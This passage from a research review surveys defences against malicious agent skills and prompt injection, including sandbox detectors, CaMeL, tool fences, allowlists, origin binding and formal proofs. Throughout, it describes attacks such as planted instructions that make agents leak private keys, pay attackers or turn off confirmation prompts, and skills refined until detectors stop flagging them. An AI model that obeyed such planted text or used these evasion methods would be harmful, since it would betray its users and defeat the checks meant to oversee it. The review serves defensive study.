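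A tester might expose this kind of steering by giving the agent the same programming requests with and without the skill, then looking for a package that appears only with it. Some harmless skills also recommend packages, so the tester would still have to check whether the package was trustworthy. Comparing summaries this way would be harder because two honest summaries can differ in many details.

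### How SandyClaw handled package steering

*Trust Me, Import This* tested eight existing detectors on steering skills that the researchers had optimised for each of five models. SandyClaw, Permiso's commercial sandbox, classified the skills for all five models as malicious. The other detectors' results varied widely.

| Detector | Method | Result for the five models' skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco scanner, without a language model | Reads files | Missed all |
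| SkillRisk | Reads files | Missed all |
| SkillCheck from Repello AI | Reads files | Flagged all as low risk |
| Snyk Agent Red Teaming | Probes with hostile inputs | Flagged all |
| Cisco scanner, with a language model | Reads files | Missed all |
| SkillCheck from Mondoo | Reads files with patterns and a classifier | Missed all |
| SkillProbe | Several language-model agents review the skill | Missed all |
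| SandyClaw | Runs the skill and uses a language model | Flagged all |

SandyClaw's result shows that a sandbox product can flag this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that running the skill exposed it. SandyClaw also uses a language model to assess the skill, and the researchers suggest that this may have contributed. Both SandyClaw and Cisco's scanner used GPT-4.1 in the test, so the model alone can't explain the difference in their results. The two products may have given it different instructions or different evidence. Testing SandyClaw's language model on the skill's text alone would help separate these explanations.

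The comparison covers only malicious skills, so it gives no false-positive rate. The main attack settings also rewarded skills only for getting the package recommended. A penalty for looking suspicious might have produced skills that were harder to detect.

The researchers then used SandyClaw's reported reasons to revise a skill for one of the five models. SandyClaw downgraded its verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious" and changed its assessment of the run from "prevented" to "benign". Yet after revision against the detectors' feedback, the attack still placed the chosen package in 65.5% of the agent's responses, down from 89.7%. A marketplace that sent suspicious skills to human reviewers might still stop it.

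### Which remedies researchers have tested

Ji and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is an agent trained to follow every branch of a skill's instructions. Malware researchers use a similar technique, forced execution, to push a program through steps it would normally take only with certain inputs. A forced-execution agent could address the largest group of SkillDetonate's misses, in which the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't act on it. DataSentinel shows that training can make a model more likely to obey planted instructions, although its model only had to write text. Ji and colleagues haven't tested such an agent on skills.

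Having the sandboxed agent follow every branch of a skill's instructions could also create false alarms. A harmless backup skill might tell the agent to delete old files only after the user confirms. The sandboxed agent might delete them without confirmation, and the record would show damage that an ordinary user would never suffer.

A simpler change is to count the agent's refusal as evidence of an attack, as *MalSkillBench* does for attacks in written instructions. This could detect attacks that the agent recognised, but not those it skipped without comment.

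Ji and colleagues also suggest more realistic environments, imitations of outside services, and repeated runs with varied requests. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) tests a system that combines several of these ideas.

1. A language model reads the skill and lists the tools and sensitive resources it might use.
2. The system writes ordinary-sounding tasks that should exercise those tools.
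3. It prepares the files, fake credentials and stored memories that each task needs.
4. An agent carries out the task with only that skill enabled. If the skill needs an unavailable service, such as Gmail, a fake version records what the agent tries to do.
5. If the run fails before it reaches the relevant part of the skill, another model diagnoses the problem and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
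6. The system judges the record of the run. It still labels the skill malicious if the agent recognised and refused a harmful step.

To illustrate the need for preparation, Lan and Xiao describe a skill that organises files and sends some away for "review". The skill may look harmless when run in a folder without sensitive files. If the tester adds a file containing login details, the run can show whether the skill selects and sends it.

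On 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, the system caught 44 of the malicious ones (88%) and flagged four of the harmless ones (8%). The scanner with the highest overall accuracy in the comparison caught 70% and flagged 12%. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 76% to 94% for the system's detection rate and 3% to 19% for its false-positive rate.

Lan and Xiao also revised 20 malicious skills over several rounds. In each round, a program produced four new versions of a skill, and the researchers kept the one the scanners scored as least suspicious. The scanners' detection collapsed after one or two rounds, while the new system caught 19 or 20 of the 20 skills in every round. Because the versions were chosen to evade the scanners, the result shows that the new system can withstand changes meant to hide an attack from scanners, but not how it would perform against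 an attacker who kept the versions that the system's own runs had missed.

The system also depends on the first model noticing which parts of a skill need testing. This is easier than recognising an attack, because the model only has to identify that a skill might read files or send email. But if it overlooks a tool or a trigger, the later steps may never test it.

The main results compare the complete system with scanners that read files, so they don't show how much realistic files, fake services or repeated attempts each contributed. A more direct test would take the skills that SkillDetonate missed, add one remedy at a time, and count both the attacks that appeared and the harmless skills that were newly flagged.

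## Limiting an agent's actions whatever it has read

A clean sandbox run doesn't rule out a theft under other conditions. Containment limits what the agent can do, so it works even if nobody recognises the attack. If the operating system stops an agent from opening the user's private key, no planted instruction, however worded or delivered, can make the agent send it. Repeated attempts don't weaken a properly enforced limit. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) that a detector has to succeed against every present and future way of hiding an instruction, and lets through whatever its builders didn't anticipate.

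The case for detection starts with the drawbacks of limiting an agent's actions. Blocking an agent from sending email stops it from leaking secrets that way, but also stops it from answering the user's email. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that a monitor that refuses every request would count as secure, so developers have to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks. An agent can also do harm through the actions it is still allowed to take, such as paying a false bill when it has permission to pay bills.

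### Limits on files and network connections

The simplest limits come from the operating system. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three that its security testers consider mandatory for coding agents:

- no network connections except to known, approved addresses
- no writing to files outside the project the agent is working on
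- no changes by the agent to its own configuration files, wherever they are.

In the converter example, the network limit would stop the script from sending the private key to the outside address. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project, which would stop the script from opening the key.

An operating-system limit covers every process inside the sandbox, however it started. The agent's own software could check each tool call instead, but it can't control what a script does once a call has started it.

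The rule about configuration files addresses a flaw that researchers found in GitHub Copilot in 2025. A planted comment in a source file could make the agent turn off its confirmation prompts and then run a command. According to *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), Microsoft's VS Code editor now makes the agent ask before it edits those settings.

People who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without reading. NVIDIA therefore wants approval required only for exceptions, with a new approval each time. Dongol's analysis supports having users approve the exact action. If a user approves "send an email" in general, a planted instruction can make the agent send a different email first under that approval.

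Containment software can also have flaws. Smalley (2026) reported in the October article *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a weakness in Vercel Sandbox could let an agent send data outside its approved network.

### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one, so an instruction planted in that result can change the agent's next call. In a plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of calls before it reads any untrusted content.

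Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read today's calendar, then email the result to the boss's address. A planted line in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. It can still change the email's text, because the agent writes the email after reading the calendar.

A fixed plan also has to allow for everything that might happen during the task. *Kaer* (2026) proposes letting a planner that is given no untrusted text revise the plan when something goes wrong. The agent doing the work can report a problem only by choosing from a fixed list of conditions. A compromised agent could report a false problem but couldn't pass on an instruction, and each condition allows only certain repairs.

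### How CaMeL separates planning from data

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) replaces the list of steps with a computer program and divides the work between two language models.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a Python program for the task. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool output as a variable.
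3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, such as the amount on a bill, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

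Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs. For example, if the program accepts an invitation only when the user is free, a false calendar entry could change whether it accepts. But untrusted text can't add a branch that the planning model didn't write.

The protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The first agent handles a web page as data, but may then include the page's text in a message to the second agent. The second agent's planning model treats the whole message as its user's request, including the planted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool output.

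### Security and usefulness in tests

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on an adaptation of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. They ran 949 fixed attacks per model and switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results show the effect of separating planning from data. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
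| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL worked by crossing from one agent to another. The test provides little evidence about how much CaMeL helps the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, because they resisted almost all the attacks without it. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model in a large-scale test.

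CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate on a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks with no attacks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for tool outputs it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

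*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. However, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of ten defences on five models, found that CaMeL substantially reduced the completion of harmless tasks, and did so more than any other defence on four of the models. CaMeL was also the most effective defence overall.

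Ma and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a language model revised each injection up to six times, knowing only whether earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. They raised the success rate against the text classifier PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%. Two defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better:

- **Progent**, which limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, allowed 7.7% of the attacks and lowered task completion by at most 7 points on any model.
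- **DRIFT**, which also restricts the agent to a plan but uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions, allowed 6.4%. It lowered task completion by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini.

Restricting actions therefore helped against revised attacks, and it didn't always reduce the agent's usefulness as much as CaMeL did. But how useful the agent remains depends on the task. When users left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, PIGuard let through 54.2% of the revised attacks. Progent and DRIFT let through at most 11%, partly because they often permitted only reading on such tasks, which also prevented the agent from carrying out the to-do list.

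The quality of the policy matters too. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that its system, CoDA, stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo. But the researchers gave CoDA an ideal policy for each task, which a real user or developer would have to write or generate.

Even a well-designed limit can fail to stop an attack that supplies false data instead of a new instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks against CaMeL, which reduced their success rate from 49.1% to 25.0% without its data policies and to 23.1% with them. The attacks could cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong value, which the program then used in a permitted call.

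### Withdrawing tools after untrusted text arrives

A "fence" takes tools away from an agent once it has read untrusted text. Suppose an agent can summarise emails and fetch web pages. When it opens an email, a monitor withdraws the web tool, so an instruction planted in the email can't make the agent send private data to an attacker's website. The agent can still summarise the email.

The fence has to take effect no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol considers an agent that reads an email, looks up a private account number and only then gives up its sending tool. A line planted in the email could make the agent send the number before the fence takes effect. If the fence took effect just before the lookup, it would protect the account number but not private data already in the agent's memory.

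An agent can safely get its tools back in a new session if nothing carries over from the old one. If it gets them back while the email is still in the model's context, it can still follow the instruction planted in that email.

A less restrictive rule blocks outgoing email only after both untrusted text and sensitive data have reached the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this in five trials. The rule stopped the attack every time and still allowed a harmless email, whereas an agent with only a written warning leaked the data in all five. The test is too small to show how often the rule would interrupt ordinary work.

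### Paying a bill in AgentDojo

Dongol's second paper, from November 2026, analyses an AgentDojo banking task that shows how much the choice of limit matters. The user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the bill contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker as well. If the model follows it, the agent makes two payments instead of one.

Blocking the payment tool once the agent has read untrusted text stops the theft, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill, which it has to read first. An allowlist of the user's known billers lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to the attacker's account. The allowlist still permits a second payment to a listed biller if the injected instruction asks for one.

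Capping the agent at one payment wouldn't fully solve this, because the planted payment could come first. The table compares the options from Dongol's analysis, plus a CaMeL-style program.

| Limit | The bill itself | Extra payment to an unlisted account | Second payment to a listed biller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paid | Paid if the model obeys | Paid if the model obeys |
| Fence on payments | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
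| Allowlist of billers | Paid | Blocked | Paid if the model obeys |
| Fixed program with one payment command | Paid | Impossible | Impossible |

The fixed program looks best here, but it takes the account number and amount from the bill. Adding the allowlist would stop it from paying an unlisted account, though not from overpaying a listed biller.

### What the machine-checked proofs establish

Dongol asks whether an attacker can make an agent do something that no untrusted content could make a reference agent do. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

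The property that covers actions is called relative integrity. Let T(*r*) be the trusted inputs in a run *r*, such as the user's request, and let TE(*r*) be the sequence of trusted inputs and actions. If two runs of the real agent satisfy

T(*r*₁) = T(*r*₂) and TE(*r*₁) ≠ TE(*r*₂),

something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker's text, has changed what the agent did. Relative integrity then requires reference runs *v*₁ and *v*₂, with the same starting memory and trusted inputs, such that

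TE(*v*₁) = TE(*r*₁) and TE(*v*₂) = TE(*r*₂).

In the banking example, the undefended agent makes one payment after reading an honest bill and two after reading the attacked bill. The reference agent's plan contains only one payment command, so no reference run can match the attacked one, and the undefended agent therefore fails.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the right person gets paid. If a planted line changes the payee on an invoice, the agent still meets the definition, because an attacker could have written that payee on the invoice in the ordinary way and the reference agent would have paid them. Dongol treats this as a weakness that the developer has to fix in the plan.

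Relative security is the corresponding property for leaks, and relative robustness covers leaks and actions together. Dongol proves that a fence gives an agent all three properties, whatever the plan and whichever planted instructions the model obeys. The fence must withdraw every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and nothing may restore those tools while the model retains the untrusted text. The proof also depends on several assumptions:

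- A trusted planner fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, and trusted software runs it.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- Attackers can't write to sources that the system treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations doesn't qualify.
- Attackers can't see refused requests or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted text.
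- Each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and the timing doesn't depend on the user's secrets.

The allowlist guarantee is narrower, since it covers only injections that pay an unlisted account. Neither proof applies to an ordinary agent that chooses each step as it goes, because it has no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. Dongol also excludes groups of agents, as well as tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The results concern simplified models of these systems, so a mistake in the real software could still let an attack through.

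### Tying important actions to the origin of their data

A fence withdraws a tool for the rest of a session, even if the agent has a good reason to use it. Origin binding instead checks where the data behind each important action came from. It uses the same kind of label as SkillDetonate's taint tracking, but uses it to block actions during real work rather than to judge a test run.

Yocam and colleagues apply this approach to instructions that stay hidden until a tool decodes them. In their system, every tool call passes through a trusted layer of software.

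1. When a tool decodes hidden or encoded content, the layer labels the result as untrusted.
2. Anything that another tool produces from that result receives the same label. A cryptographic code prevents an agent from changing the label unnoticed.
3. The layer also records which untrusted content has reached each agent's context.
4. Before an important action, such as sending an email, the layer checks its own records. It blocks the action if untrusted content contributed to the data or has reached the agent's context.

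The researchers tested 24 attacks designed to evade scanners. All of them succeeded without a defence, and 62.5% got past each of two text scanners, but none got past the origin check. The system also blocked a third of legitimate tasks at first. All of them could be completed after the researchers added a recorded approval step, which can mark content as trusted, but a mistaken approval would let an attack through.

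ROPE, another system in Ma and colleagues' comparison, allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it traces back to the user. It let through at most 11% of attacks on each type of task and lowered task completion by no more than 7 points. Ma and colleagues developed ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Which designs are in use

Companies already use operating-system limits. Several coding agents run inside sandboxes, and Claude's web interface restricted network traffic when Schmotz and colleagues tried their malicious skill. The change to VS Code, a widely used product, also added a limit on configuration files.

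Designs that fix a plan in advance appear to be at an earlier stage. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that researchers have applied them only to simple environments with a small, well-defined set of actions. Websites are harder because they don't usually list every possible action and its effects. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) nevertheless argues that web agents should write a program first whenever the user's request determines the steps. This would require websites to offer trusted software interfaces that the program could call.

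Controlling a whole computer makes planning harder still, because the planning model has to allow for many possible screen states before it has seen any of them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for such tasks contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. These are research systems, so their results don't show how well CaMeL would work in everyday commercial use.

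### What detection still adds

Containment can stop an attack without anyone learning that it happened. In a fixed-program agent, a request for a second payment planted in a bill never becomes a tool call, so the monitor has no refused action to record. A text detector might flag the bill, and the company could then block the sender and look for similar messages to other customers. A marketplace can likewise remove a skill that a sandbox has found malicious, which protects users whose agents have weaker limits.

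Detection can also cover misuse of permitted actions, such as a second payment to a listed biller or a summary that leaves out complaints. A network limit can't stop either if the agent uses only approved connections. NVIDIA's guidance excludes misleading output and leaves it to the user. A check that compares each action with the user's request, as Agent-Sentry's judge does, could flag a payment the user never asked for.

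Such a check will still make mistakes, and MELON's failures show that an attacker may learn to avoid it. But an allowlist limits the damage from a missed attack, because the money can go only to a known biller. The check is also needed less often if it runs only on actions that the limits permit and that could do serious harm.
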